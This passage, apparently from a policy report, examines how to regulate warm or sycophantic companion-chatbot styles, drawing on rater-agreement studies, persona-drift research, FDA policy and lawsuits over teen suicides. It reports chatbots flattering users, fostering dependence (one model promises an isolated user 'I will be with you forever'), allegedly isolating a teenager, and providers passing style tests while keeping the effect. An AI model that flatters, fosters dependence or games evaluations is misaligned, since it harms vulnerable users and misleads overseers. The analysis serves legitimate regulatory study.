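Rathi and colleagues found a similar level of agreement when people judged how certain a phrase sounds. For each of five languages, three raters sorted GPT-4o's confidence markers into weak, moderate and strong. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for three or more raters, was 0.45 in English, 0.44 in French, 0.38 in German, 0.37 in Japanese and 0.26 in Mandarin. The raters mostly agreed on which phrases were weak. They disagreed most about whether a phrase was moderate or strong, which is the distinction a rule against excessive certainty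 would depend on.

These kappas can be converted into rough rates of agreement. In GPT-4o's English answers, about 42% of the markers were strong, 54% moderate and 4% weak. If the raters used the categories in those proportions, two raters would agree 47% of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.45 would mean that they agreed on about 71% of phrases. In Mandarin, 80% of the markers were strong, so raters would agree about two-thirds of the time by chance, and a kappa of 0.26 would still mean roughly 75% agreement. The lower Mandarin kappa is therefore not good evidence that Mandarin speakers judge certainty less consistently. In either language, though, a provider fined for one "strong" phrase could often find a rater who called it moderate.

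How well raters agree on sycophancy depends on what they are asked to judge. In *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), they judged whether a model had given way to the user on an answer, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.87). In *The Granularity Gap* (2026), they agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic and poorly on how sycophantic it was. In *FIGS* (2026), trained raters gave the same severity score only 53% to 55% of the time, though their scores were within one point of each other on a four-point scale about 92% of the time. Regulators could average such scores over many replies, but the scores are too inconsistent to set fines based on the severity of each reply.

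| What raters judged | Raw agreement | Kappa or a similar measure |
|---|---|---|
| Invented personal details (Huang and colleagues) | 95% | 0.90 |
| Giving way on an answer (*Talked Out of the Truth*) | about 94% | 0.87 |
| Flattery (Huang and colleagues) | 90% | 0.76 |
| Claimed personal history (AnthroBench) | 87% | 0.62 |
| Sycophantic or not (*The Granularity Gap*) | not given | 0.58 |
| Validation of feelings (AnthroBench) | 70% | 0.27 |
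| Sycophancy on a five-point scale (*The Granularity Gap*) | not given | 0.21 |
| Empathy (AnthroBench) | 56% | 0.11 |

The result for flattery is better than the criticism of New York's clause would suggest. But it comes from only 20 replies, rated by members of the research group using a written rubric. New York's law has no such rubric, though the attorney general could supply one by regulation. AI judges using the same rubric did worse, matching the human raters on flattery only 65% to 70% of the time.

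AI judges can also look more reliable than they are. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that researchers often pool several people's ratings into one label, which can make an AI judge seem as good as a person when the people disagree. Its examples come from software tasks, but tests of sycophancy also pool ratings. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), GPT-4o matched the majority label of three raters 81.5% of the time, while individual raters matched one another 75.2% of the time. A majority label is easier to match than one person's opinion, so the higher figure doesn't make GPT-4o the better rater.

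Ratings of a chatbot's style are much more dependable when averaged across its replies than when taken one reply at a time. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared people's ratings with those of AI judges and found a correlation of only 0.14 for how deferential a single reply was. Agreement was substantially better for each model's average. Regulators would therefore have stronger evidence for penalizing a measured rate of flattery above a set limit than for penalizing each compliment.

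### Whether a requested tone lasts

A provider that wants to comply also has to keep its chatbot's style steady. In *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026) tested whether a chatbot told to be cold would stay cold. They prepared 100 scripts, each with 100 user messages about entertainment, finance, medicine or mental health. They ran every script through three models (DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) in three styles (default, sarcastic and cold), producing 90,000 replies. The cold instruction told the model to be helpful but distant, without empathy, flattery or human-like language. An AI judge scored each reply on seven-point scales.

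Over the first 33 turns, the instruction lowered the score for empathic language by 2.6 to 3.2 points compared with the default style, and the score for human-likeness by 2.5 to 2.7 points. All three models' replies then became warmer. Over 100 turns, the score for empathic language rose by about 0.8 points in DeepSeek-V3, 0.6 in GPT-4o-mini and 0.5 in Gemini.

Reani and colleagues call this "affective default lock-in", which seems too strong. On the two scores combined, the gap between the cold and default styles shrank from 2.71 to 1.96 points in DeepSeek-V3, from 2.61 to 2.12 in GPT-4o-mini and from 2.97 to 2.51 in Gemini, so 72% to 85% of the initial gap remained late in the conversations. The sarcastic style faded much more in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, where its gap from the default style shrank by over half.

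However, the cold style faded about twice as fast in conversations about finance, medicine and mental health as in those about entertainment. A chatbot could pass a short test on neutral topics and still grow warmer with a distressed user.

The finding on empathy is more reliable than the one on human-likeness. The judge's scores differed from people's average ratings by a mean of 0.4 points for empathy and 2 points for human-likeness, and the 2-point error was larger than any change the judge was supposed to detect. The judge also saw sample ratings from the same stage of a conversation as the reply it was scoring, so if people had rated a few late samples as warmer, it might have repeated that pattern. Because the user's messages were fixed in advance, no user could object to a cold answer or leave.

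### Drift in emotional conversations

A chatbot can also lose the character its developer gave it without anyone asking it to. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) studies this in three open-weight models, Gemma 2, Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. The researchers had each model play 275 characters, such as a bard, a ghost and a consultant, and recorded its internal numbers. They subtracted the average for these characters from the average for the model's ordinary behaviour, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis shows how close it is to its default character. Kirk and colleagues used a similar kind of direction to vary friendliness.

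Other language models then played users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The tested models stayed close to their default character when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. How close a model was to its default depended mainly on the user's latest message, so emotional content seems to matter more than the length of the conversation.

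Drift made bad replies more likely, though it didn't always lead to them. In one conversation, Qwen replied "I will be with you forever" to a simulated user who had decided never to talk to anyone else again.

To limit the drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor on the model's position along the axis:

adjusted numbers = original numbers + (floor − position) × axis, if the position is below the floor

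If the floor is 5 and the model's position is 3, the method adds 2 units in the direction of the default character. If the position is 7, it changes nothing. The researchers applied the method at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

This reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. But the 60% comes from prompts meant to trick a model into playing a harmful character. For emotional conversations, the evidence is a handful of examples that the researchers replayed with the floor in place. With the floor, Qwen still comforted the isolated user but encouraged contact with other people. None of the three models was among the most capable available, and no real users took part.

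The method also preserves whatever character the developer trained. Llama is patient and supportive by default, so the floor would keep it warm. That could help a provider obey a rule against posing as someone's only friend, but not a rule against warmth. An outside auditor would need access to the model's internal numbers to check that the floor was in place. Without that access, the auditor would have to test the replies.

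### Passing the test while keeping the effect

Suppose a law forbids chatbots to claim feelings, and a teenager tells one about being bullied. The chatbot may not write, "I feel honoured that you told me, and I'll always be here," but it could write, "You've carried this since September without telling anyone. What did she say at lunch today?" The second reply claims no feelings and doesn't contain the word "I", but it still conveys memory and attention and invites another message. A ban on claimed feelings would allow it, though New York's limit on memory might catch the mention of September.

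Nobody has tested whether attentive replies that don't claim feelings create as much attachment as replies that do. The friendly models in Kirk and colleagues' trial both claimed feelings and were attentive, so the trial can't show which caused the attachment. If the claimed feelings caused most of it, banning them would greatly reduce attachment even if the models stayed attentive.

The four 2024 chatbots in the AnthroBench study mostly built rapport through empathy and validation and seldom claimed a body or a family, so they already resembled what such a ban might produce. Raters agree fairly well on whether a chatbot claims a personal history but hardly at all on whether it shows empathy. A regulator that enforces only what raters can agree on would therefore not restrict the most common relationship-building behaviour.

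A provider can also train its chatbot on a published test. Huang and colleagues released their opening messages in May 2026 but kept the longer conversations secret. Grok-4.7 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September, had the two lowest violation rates on both sets, so their scores don't seem to come from memorising the public messages. But the secret conversations test the same nine rules, so they can't detect a chatbot that builds attachment in ways the rules don't mention.

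### Rules on wording and rules on effects

The alternative is to regulate what happens to users, which neither AnthroBench nor EUDAIMONIA measures directly. The AnthroBench researchers checked their test with 1,101 people, who rated a chatbot with many human-like behaviours at 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and one with few at 3.25. This shows that the test predicts how human a chatbot seems, but not whether anyone is harmed. Huang and colleagues likewise describe the violations they identify as precursors of harm, not as harm itself.

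*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports nine studies with 10,101 participants. The researchers counted manipulative cues in a model's replies and separately measured whether participants changed their beliefs or behaviour, compared with people who had only read information cards. A regulator could do the same for attachment by counting behaviours to screen for suspect chatbots, then running a trial with users to test whether the style affects attachment.

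Such a trial would be expensive. It would need roughly 1,500 people in each group for a month to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in dependence as large as the one Kirk and colleagues found (about 4 percentage points). Providers couldn't repeat this for every update. OpenAI released and withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, before such a trial could have finished.

| Rule | What an enforcer needs | How a provider could get around it |
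|---|---|---|
| No express claim to be human | One transcript | Imply it with talk of sleep or childhood |
| Flattery in no more than a set share of test replies | A rubric, trained raters and many replies | Train the chatbot on the test |
| No more dependence than with a plain version | About 3,000 people for a month | Choose users and topics that produce little attachment |

A provider could make almost any persona look safe by having its participants discuss tax policy, because in Kirk and colleagues' trial the topic affected reliance more than the persona did. The regulator would therefore have to choose the topics and recruit the users.

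Companies could also monitor effects continuously. Picano and Niyato (2026), in *Shielded Trajectory Sampling for Personalized Relational Safety in Conversational AI*, propose a system that estimates how far a user has moved through five stages, from using the chatbot as a tool to replacing human relationships with it. Before each reply, the system rules out any type of response that would leave it unable to keep the predicted risk of reaching a harmful stage below a set limit. This addresses harm that builds up across individually harmless messages. So far, the researchers have tested the system's decisions only on simulated users, and its safety limit holds only if real people react as its models predict. The system would also have to keep a running estimate of each user's emotional dependence, which is among the most sensitive information a chatbot company could hold.

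## The comparison with drug policy

Medicines regulators already judge products by their effects on people, as a chatbot regulator would have to do under a rule about attachment or dependence. This may be why critics of companion chatbots often compare them to drugs. Brookings' *Why AI companions need public health regulation, not tech oversight* (2025), a commentary from an American think tank, argues that companions endanger children's health and that governments should keep them from minors and remove their addictive features, as they would with a harmful medicine. But it presents as fact that a Character.AI chatbot convinced a boy to kill himself, which is an allegation from his parents' lawsuit.

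### Four ways to regulate a drug

Governments control drugs in several ways, and "regulate it like a drug" could mean any of them.

| Regime | What it assumes | A chatbot equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Approval after trials | The product on sale is the one that was tested | No companion persona goes on sale until a trial shows it is safe |
| Prescription | A professional can tell who will benefit | A doctor unlocks a therapy chatbot for a patient |
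| Age-limited sale with warnings | Adults can weigh the risk, and sellers can check ages | Only verified adults can choose an affectionate persona |
| Prohibition | The harm outweighs any legitimate use, and the state can cut off supply | No chatbot may tell a user that it loves them |

Approval is a poor fit for most chatbots because they change quickly. Brookings estimates that the process the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires takes about nine years for a drug and seven for a medical device. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's manner and began changing it back within a week. The maker of a therapy chatbot could agree to freeze one model and one set of instructions, but a general assistant that never changed would soon be out of date.

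Requiring a prescription makes sense when there is an illness to treat. Making lonely adults get a doctor's permission for a chatbot with a friendly tone would be absurd, and the doctor would have little evidence to go on. Even the Therabot trial didn't compare a warm version of its chatbot with a plain one.

Age-limited sale is the closest to what New York has done, and it suits products that are obviously companions. But people who buy whisky know what they are getting, while a teenager who starts using a chatbot for homework may be confiding in it some weeks later. Online age checks also make many more mistakes than a shop assistant checking an identity card.

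Prohibition is appropriate for a chatbot's false claim to hold a medical licence, because users lose nothing of value without it. But it is a poor way to regulate warmth, since many people enjoy a friendly chatbot and the average user in the trials suffered no measurable harm.

### How much a persona resembles a drug

Chatbots resemble drugs in some ways. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, friendly versions produced more attachment than cold ones, much as a drug's effect depends on the dose. Addiction researchers distinguish wanting a drug from liking it, because heavy users can crave a drug they no longer enjoy. Some participants in the trial likewise came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but this was almost as common with the cold versions, so it is weak evidence of a drug-like effect. Most chatbot users, like most drinkers, don't become dependent, so rules on either product restrict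 many people to protect a few.

The comparison between the sellers is also imperfect. Brookings says that AI companies need to keep people online for as long as possible and design their chatbots accordingly. That is plausible for services that sell advertising, but a subscriber on a flat monthly fee costs the provider more with every message. The provider may therefore limit use to save money, which few bars do. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collects 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a company changed or ended a companion in use. In seven, the company reduced how much users could talk or how much of their history they could keep, and in five of those its reasons were commercial.

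Dose is a more serious problem for the analogy. Beer is safer with less alcohol, but in Kirk and colleagues' trial, attachment peaked when the chatbot was moderately friendly. The topic of conversation also mattered, and people may use the same assistant to prepare a tax return and to talk about a divorce.

The largest difference between a chatbot and a drug is that a chatbot works through language. A sleeping pill works even on someone who can't read the label, whereas "I'll always be here" affects only a reader who understands it and at least partly believes it. Because the effect depends on the reader, a regulator can't measure the dose by counting sentences.

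Psychotherapy is a medical treatment that works through language. In TU Dresden's *Virtual companions, real responsibility* (2025), the psychiatrist Falk Gerrik Verhees argues that AI characters need regulation because they use the same language as clinicians to simulate trust. Governments control psychotherapy mainly by licensing therapists, without approving what they say in advance. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, the FDA is considering a similar approach for medical AI, with competence tests loosely inspired by how clinicians earn their credentials. This model fits conversation better than drug approval does, because a licence depends on how someone performs across many cases. However, an update can change a chatbot's behaviour overnight, which doesn't happen with a licensed therapist.

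### The claim that triggers a medical review

Suppose two companies sell identical chatbots that reply warmly. One advertises its chatbot as a treatment for depression and the other as someone to talk to. Depressed people might use either, but only the first company has clearly made a medical device. In American law, that depends on whether the maker intends the product to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease.

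FDA leaves much of the software below that threshold alone. Apps that offer motivational tips aren't medical devices at all, according to the law firm Venable (2025). Other mental health apps may count as devices but pose so little risk that the agency chooses not to enforce its requirements. A company can therefore avoid review by being careful about what it promises. Slingshot AI, for example, presents Ash, its app for stress and relationship problems, as a wellness product and repeatedly tells users that the app can't diagnose them.

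Critics want the test to depend on how people use a chatbot. Data & Society's *Comment to the FDA on Generative AI-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* reports that language models regularly function as mental health tools, which complicates the idea of intended use. The Dresden researchers think any chatbot that gives therapy-like guidance should count as a medical device. They have a good case against a product that is presented as a therapist but disclaims that role in small print.

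General assistants are harder to classify. Some of ChatGPT's users write about suicide in any given week, so a test based on use could make the whole product a medical device, including the features people use to fix spreadsheets. The provider might then train it to refuse any conversation about feelings, which would leave a person in crisis with less help than before. A narrower test could cover only features that the provider designs or promotes for treatment, but people would still confide in the chatbot outside those features.

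### FDA's position since November 2025

The FDA has not taken up the wider test. Its *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025) summarises a meeting of the agency's outside advisers on 6 November 2025, where the chair began by ruling general chatbots out of scope. By then the agency had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for mental health.

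The advisers discussed a hypothetical therapy chatbot that doctors could prescribe to adults with major depression. They thought it could shorten waiting times, but they wanted trials to compare it with something better than a waiting list, the only comparison in Therabot's trial. They also wanted companies to track overuse after launch and warn against it on labels. They thought sale without a prescription would be much riskier, especially if the chatbot made its own diagnoses. They were strongly uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by people aged 21 or under.

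Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth, who presented Therabot to the advisers, said that users can be expected to bond with a mental health tool, and that a good design directs this bond towards treatment instead of companionship. A medical reviewer might therefore accept the kind of warmth that New York forbids with children, if it serves treatment.

In January 2026 the FDA updated its guidance on wellness products and on software that supports clinical decisions. Boubker (2026), of the law firm Foley & Lardner, calls the change a relaxation. On 18 August the agency published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it says is neither draft guidance nor a change of policy. The comment period closed on 19 October, and RAPS's *GenAI* counts more than 500 responses.

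The FDA's discussion paper proposes rating a device's risk on two scales. One measures how independently the device operates, from only informing people to acting on its own, and the other measures how bad it would be to rely on a wrong output. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper doesn't settle which functions count as devices, and that formal guidance may be years away.

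Neither scale fits a persona well. A chatbot that confidently tells a patient to stop taking a drug would score high on both. An affectionate companion that gives no advice and makes no factual errors would score low, even if its users were emotionally dependent on it. If the FDA keeps this framework, device review will address some risks of an authoritative style but largely miss the risk of users becoming attached.

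As of September 2026, no device on the American market used generative AI in a regulated way, MedTech Dive reported. But a few companies can now treat patients before they have authorisation. In August, according to MedTech Dive, FDA admitted the behavioural health companies Limbic and SonderMind to a pilot that exempts participants from review before sale. Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy* reports that Limbic's AI voice agent gives 20-minute therapy sessions by telephone, overseen by a clinician, to patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. FDA's *TEMPO for Digital Health Devices Pilot* limits the pilot to care supervised by a clinician, and the agency expects companies to use the data they collect to apply for authorisation later. The pilot could produce some of the first evidence on how real patients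 respond to a therapeutic persona, though its published rules don't require anyone to compare styles.

### Whether users would go elsewhere

Prohibition can push drug users towards suppliers that nobody inspects. Similarly, people attached to a companion chatbot try to recreate it on another platform or model when they lose access. Do and colleagues describe a study of 58 users of the companion service Soulmate, who often tried to recreate their companions on other platforms after it shut down in 2023. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025), an analysis of an online community for people with AI partners, found similar attempts to move a companion from GPT-4o to GPT-5. When SpicyChat's app disappeared from Apple's App Store, users had to switch to its website, which still offered the same companions.

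These people moved between commercial services, or between two ways of accessing the same one. The studies don't show anyone moving to a less regulated provider because of a rule about style, or to a model that runs on their own computer. Such a move is possible, since Kirk and colleagues used a downloadable model for their friendly personas, and a hobbyist's version would need no age check or crisis procedure. Character.AI's decision to bar minors was a good opportunity to measure substitution, because teenagers lost a service that adults kept, but Do and colleagues counted people's posts and did not track where they went.

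How much substitution matters depends on who leaves. Suppose a service has 1,000 attached users, 20 of whom have a crisis each year. A rule makes the chatbot plainer, which halves the risk for the 900 who stay, but the other 100 move to an unsupervised model. If everyone started with the same risk, the leavers accounted for 2 of the 20 crises, and the rule prevents 9 of the other 18. It therefore reduces the total unless the leavers' crises rise at least 5.5-fold, from 2 to 11. But the most attached users may be the most likely both to leave and to have a crisis. If the leavers accounted for 10 of the 20 crises, the rule prevents only 5 among those who stay, and a 50% rise in the leavers' risk would cancel the benefit.

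### What happened when companies withdrew a persona

Three changes affected many people at once.

| Service | What users lost | Notice | How some described it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role play | None | Companions had become "cold", "hollow" or "lobotomized" |
| ChatGPT, August 2025 | GPT-4o, when GPT-5 came out | None | The loss of a friend or companion |
| Character.AI, late 2025 | Open-ended chat, for under-18s | About a month | "Absolute hell" |

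The descriptions of Replika and Character.AI come from *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), which nevertheless calls Character.AI's ban a much-needed intervention. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines #Keep4o, an online campaign provoked by the removal of GPT-4o. Some campaigners missed a tool they had relied on, and others missed a companion they thought irreplaceable. According to Do and colleagues, people's judgment of the change also depended on whether OpenAI had left them a choice.

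*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares posts about two of these changes and finds that Replika's users reacted more strongly than OpenAI's, with more sadness and more language suggesting poor mental health. In the same paper, Replika users who were asked to imagine losing various things expected to mourn their AI companion more than a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant or car, but less than a pet. Bereavement seems a closer comparison than drug withdrawal, though people often misjudge how they would feel about a loss that hasn't happened.

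Do and colleagues provide the broadest evidence. They analysed about 7.1 million posts and comments from Reddit communities around 19 of their 30 events, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to classify each post for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, and a word list to measure grief. To allow for general trends, they compared these communities with others about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. Expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately after a change, as did the emotional intensity of grief. Several of these reactions were worse when users lost something that had supported the relationship, and when the company offered no help with the transition.

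The study doesn't show how many people became unwell. If 50 of a community's 1,000 daily posts come from distressed members who then start posting three times as often, their share of posts rises from 5% to about 14% even if nobody feels any worse. The study also included a change only if it provoked a documented backlash or users lost the companion altogether, so quieter changes are missing. And 14 days is too short to show whether the distress lasted.

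None of the three changes in the table altered style alone, either. Replika removed a kind of content, Character.AI took away access, and OpenAI replaced the whole model. People might react less strongly to a companion that kept its memory and interests but stopped claiming to have feelings, or they might find the familiar voice without the affection just as painful. Still, the risk is serious enough that a regulator should count it against any rule that changes existing companions.

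The burden falls mainly on people who are already attached, which is a reason to apply a rule to new accounts first and to act early, before more people form these bonds. Safety measures have so far tended to come with little care for existing users. Do and colleagues list five changes that, for safety or legal reasons, narrowed what people could say to a companion or hear from it. None came with adequate warning, and only one came with any practical help.

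### Harm reduction

Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous without requiring people to stop, for example by providing clean needles. For chatbots, it could mean reminders about time, gradual changes of persona and limits that users set for themselves. These measures are much less intrusive than a ban, but there is little evidence that they work.

Reminders are the most popular measure with lawmakers. California's SB 243 introduced a break reminder every three hours for known minors, and China requires one after two hours of continuous use. But participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached after 20 conversations of five to ten minutes over a month, each too short to trigger either reminder.

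Reminders might still help the heaviest users, if people read them. The FDA's advisers heard that people often ignore frequent alerts. One adviser, Tom Maddox, argued that reminders alone can't overcome the tendency to trust a machine, and he thought regulators might have to limit what such systems may do. These are expert opinions, and a provider could easily test them by showing the reminder to a random half of its users.

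Better evidence supports advance warning. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which people felt less loss when researchers told them beforehand that an immersive conversation with an AI would end, and the most attached participants benefited most. But losing a conversation in a study is minor compared with losing a companion of several years. Soulmate gave its users about a week's notice, and many still described the loss as a death.

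Companies can also make the change itself easier for users. Inflection let users of its chatbot Pi export their conversations. When Embodied, the maker of a children's robot called Moxie, ran out of money, it released software intended to keep the robots' basic functions working. Other companies could offer a farewell conversation, or keep the old persona for existing users while giving new ones a plainer chatbot. The link Do and colleagues found between missing support and worse reactions favours such measures, but companies that help their users may also handle a change better in other ways, which could help explain the link.

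A provider could lower a persona's warmth in small steps, as doctors taper some drugs, and Kirk and colleagues' multiplier would make this technically simple. Nobody seems to have tested whether people find this easier than a sudden change. *My Boyfriend is AI* describes a community where 22% of the discussions about models already included complaints that a companion's personality had drifted, which left members constantly unsure what would change next. A provider would have to announce a taper to avoid adding to that uncertainty.

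Limits that users set for themselves respect adult choice best. Someone could decide in advance, while calm, that the chatbot should stop at midnight or drop its affectionate persona after half an hour. But people who choose such limits have already noticed a problem, and premise 3 is about those who haven't. The limit also has to hold when the user wants to break it. A limit that can be removed with one tap is only a reminder, but one that can't be removed at all could cut off a person in crisis. A sensible version would delay any loosening until the next day and keep a plain, helpful chatbot available in the meantime.

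## The comparison with product safety

A manufacturer can sell a new kettle without first running a clinical trial. But if the kettle scalds someone, a court may ask whether it was defective, and a regulator may have it recalled. This approach suits products that change as often as chatbots do. It also makes premise 4 less demanding, because lawmakers don't have to list forbidden styles in advance. However, an injured user usually has to prove that the chatbot's design caused the injury.

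### Three kinds of defect

Under American law, a product can be defective in three ways. A kettle has a manufacturing defect if its handle is loose because of a mistake at the factory. It has a design defect if every kettle of that model tips over too easily. It has a warning defect if the maker doesn't warn buyers about a danger they wouldn't expect, such as a lid that gets hot enough to burn.

A chatbot could have a manufacturing defect if one server ran a damaged copy of the model. A single bizarre reply is harder to classify, because the developer didn't intend it but any copy of the model could have produced it. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, plaintiffs typically allege design and warning defects instead and add a claim of negligence. Negligence depends on whether the company was careful enough, while under strict product liability even a careful company can be liable.

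The usual test for a design defect comes from the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose summaries of the law many courts follow. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and leaving it out made the product unreasonably dangerous. In simplified form, the safer design wins if:

cost of the safer design < injuries it would prevent × average loss per injury

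The cost includes the company's expenses and what users lose, such as convenience or choice. California, where the largest group of private suits against OpenAI is pending, makes the test easier for plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused an injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Plaintiffs can also win by showing that the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect.

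### A plainer default, with invented numbers

Suppose a general assistant has a million adult users and a warm default style. All figures here are invented. The warmth causes 40 mental health crises a year, with an average loss of $500,000 per crisis. The provider could make a plain style the default and offer the warm one as an option, or remove the warm style.

If the default were plain, 200,000 users would switch back to the warm style. They value it at $50 a year each and account for half of the crises. Another 400,000 users like the warm style but value it at only $10 a year each and wouldn't bother to change the setting. The plain style also causes a few new crises, because it discourages some people from asking for help.

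| Compared with the warm default | Plain default, warmth optional | Plain for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Crises prevented | 20 ($10 million) | 40 ($20 million) |
| Engineering and testing | $1 million | $1 million |
| Loss to users who wouldn't change the setting | $4 million | $4 million |
| Loss to users who would switch back | none | $10 million |
| New crises | 4 ($2 million) | 8 ($4 million) |
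| Total cost | $7 million | $19 million |

The plain default passes the test because it costs $7 million and prevents $10 million of injury. A court could therefore find the warm default defective. Removing the option as well would prevent another $10 million of injury but cost another $12 million, so the law wouldn't require the provider to remove it.

The result depends on how many crises the warmth causes, which nobody knows. If it caused fewer than 28 a year instead of 40, the plain default would fail the test. Either figure is below 1 in 20,000 users, far too rare for any of the trials so far to detect.

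It is much easier to show that a safer design is feasible. OpenAI already lets users turn ChatGPT's warmth down, and Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's friendliness with a single multiplier. According to a commentary in the National Law Review, developers may object that nobody can trace a particular output to specific programming. This objection is weaker for a general style, which developers can set deliberately and compare across versions. It is stronger when a plaintiff has to show that a plainer version would have changed one conversation, because the user would have replied differently too.

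### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that Character.AI had designed its characters to pass for real people, that her son had become dependent on one based on a figure from *Game of Thrones*, and that other characters had posed as a therapist and a lover.

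On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's facts are true and asks whether they would justify a legal claim, so the ruling did not establish what caused Setzer's death. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. This was an important step because courts have usually regarded software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out.

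The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered its chatbots' output. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge rejected this argument, but she said only that she was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage. The company remained free to raise the argument again.

In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the characters' style had contributed to the death.

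Conway's distinction is hard to apply to style. A missing age check is clearly part of the app, and a character's opinion about death is clearly an expression. But a character's "I love you" is both an expression and the predictable result of how the company built the app.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* lists seven claims, including strict liability and negligence claims for both design defect and failure to warn. The Raines allege that ChatGPT presented itself as the only confidant who understood Adam and isolated him from his family. The Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study* adds the allegation that ChatGPT mentioned suicide six times as often as Adam did. The Center advised the lawyers who brought the case, so its account isn't independent.

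Lawyers in related suits give a fuller list of alleged design defects: a memory that stored intimate details, human-like mannerisms that conveyed empathy, heightened sycophancy, a tendency to prolong conversations, and constant availability. Only the mannerisms and part of the sycophancy are style in the sense used here. The Raines also allege that ChatGPT discussed methods of self-harm, which concerns content. They could therefore win without a jury deciding whether ChatGPT's tone did harm.

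Malik reports in *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit* that OpenAI's defence relies on misuse and on limits to its liability. In its answer to the complaint, the company said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, that he had suicidal thoughts before he used it, and that its terms barred minors from using it without a parent's consent. Like the Raines' claims, these come from one side of the lawsuit.

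One weakness of the misuse defence is that product law generally expects companies to plan for misuse they can foresee. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning, so it is hard to call such conversations unforeseeable now. But OpenAI published that figure six months after Adam's death, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what the company could have foreseen at the time.

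On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined the case with 11 others for joint handling in San Francisco (Superior Court of California, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported this and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all 12 cases until a new judge took over. In October, Tech Justice Law, one of the groups behind the suits, filed four more and expected them to join the proceeding. As far as public reports show, no jury had decided any of these cases.

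### The attorneys general's suits

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They mainly allege that the company called ChatGPT safe when it wasn't, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to keep them engaged and dependent. But the suits also cover medical and tax advice, children's data and AI agents that commit computer crimes, so a state could win without proving anything about ChatGPT's style.

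Arizona's suit comes closest to a case about style. The state challenges ChatGPT's design as well as its marketing, and alleges that OpenAI made it simulate compassion so that people, including minors, would talk for longer. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* sets out the reasoning that friendliness creates trust, and trust gives the chatbot's advice more weight than it deserves. The experiments on sycophantic advice only partly support this claim, which is about authority as much as attachment. In Cheng and colleagues' study, agreeing with people changed their judgement, but a warm tone made no significant difference.

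OpenAI replied that it has built protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Even with that average, a small group could be using it for hours every night.

Consumer protection law gives the states an easier case than the Raines have. A state can win by showing that OpenAI misled consumers about safety, usually without proving what caused a particular death. OpenAI could fix a misleading advertisement by changing it, but the states want more than that, including court orders to change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

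Such an order, or a settlement, could in effect become a rule about style that no legislature has voted on. To settle claims by nearly every state, Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay $18 billion and add protections for children. Levy notes that those measures bound only Meta, which quickly urged its competitors to adopt them.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, explicitly treats software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after that date. The old rules still apply to earlier products, though a new model or a substantial update would probably count as a new product.

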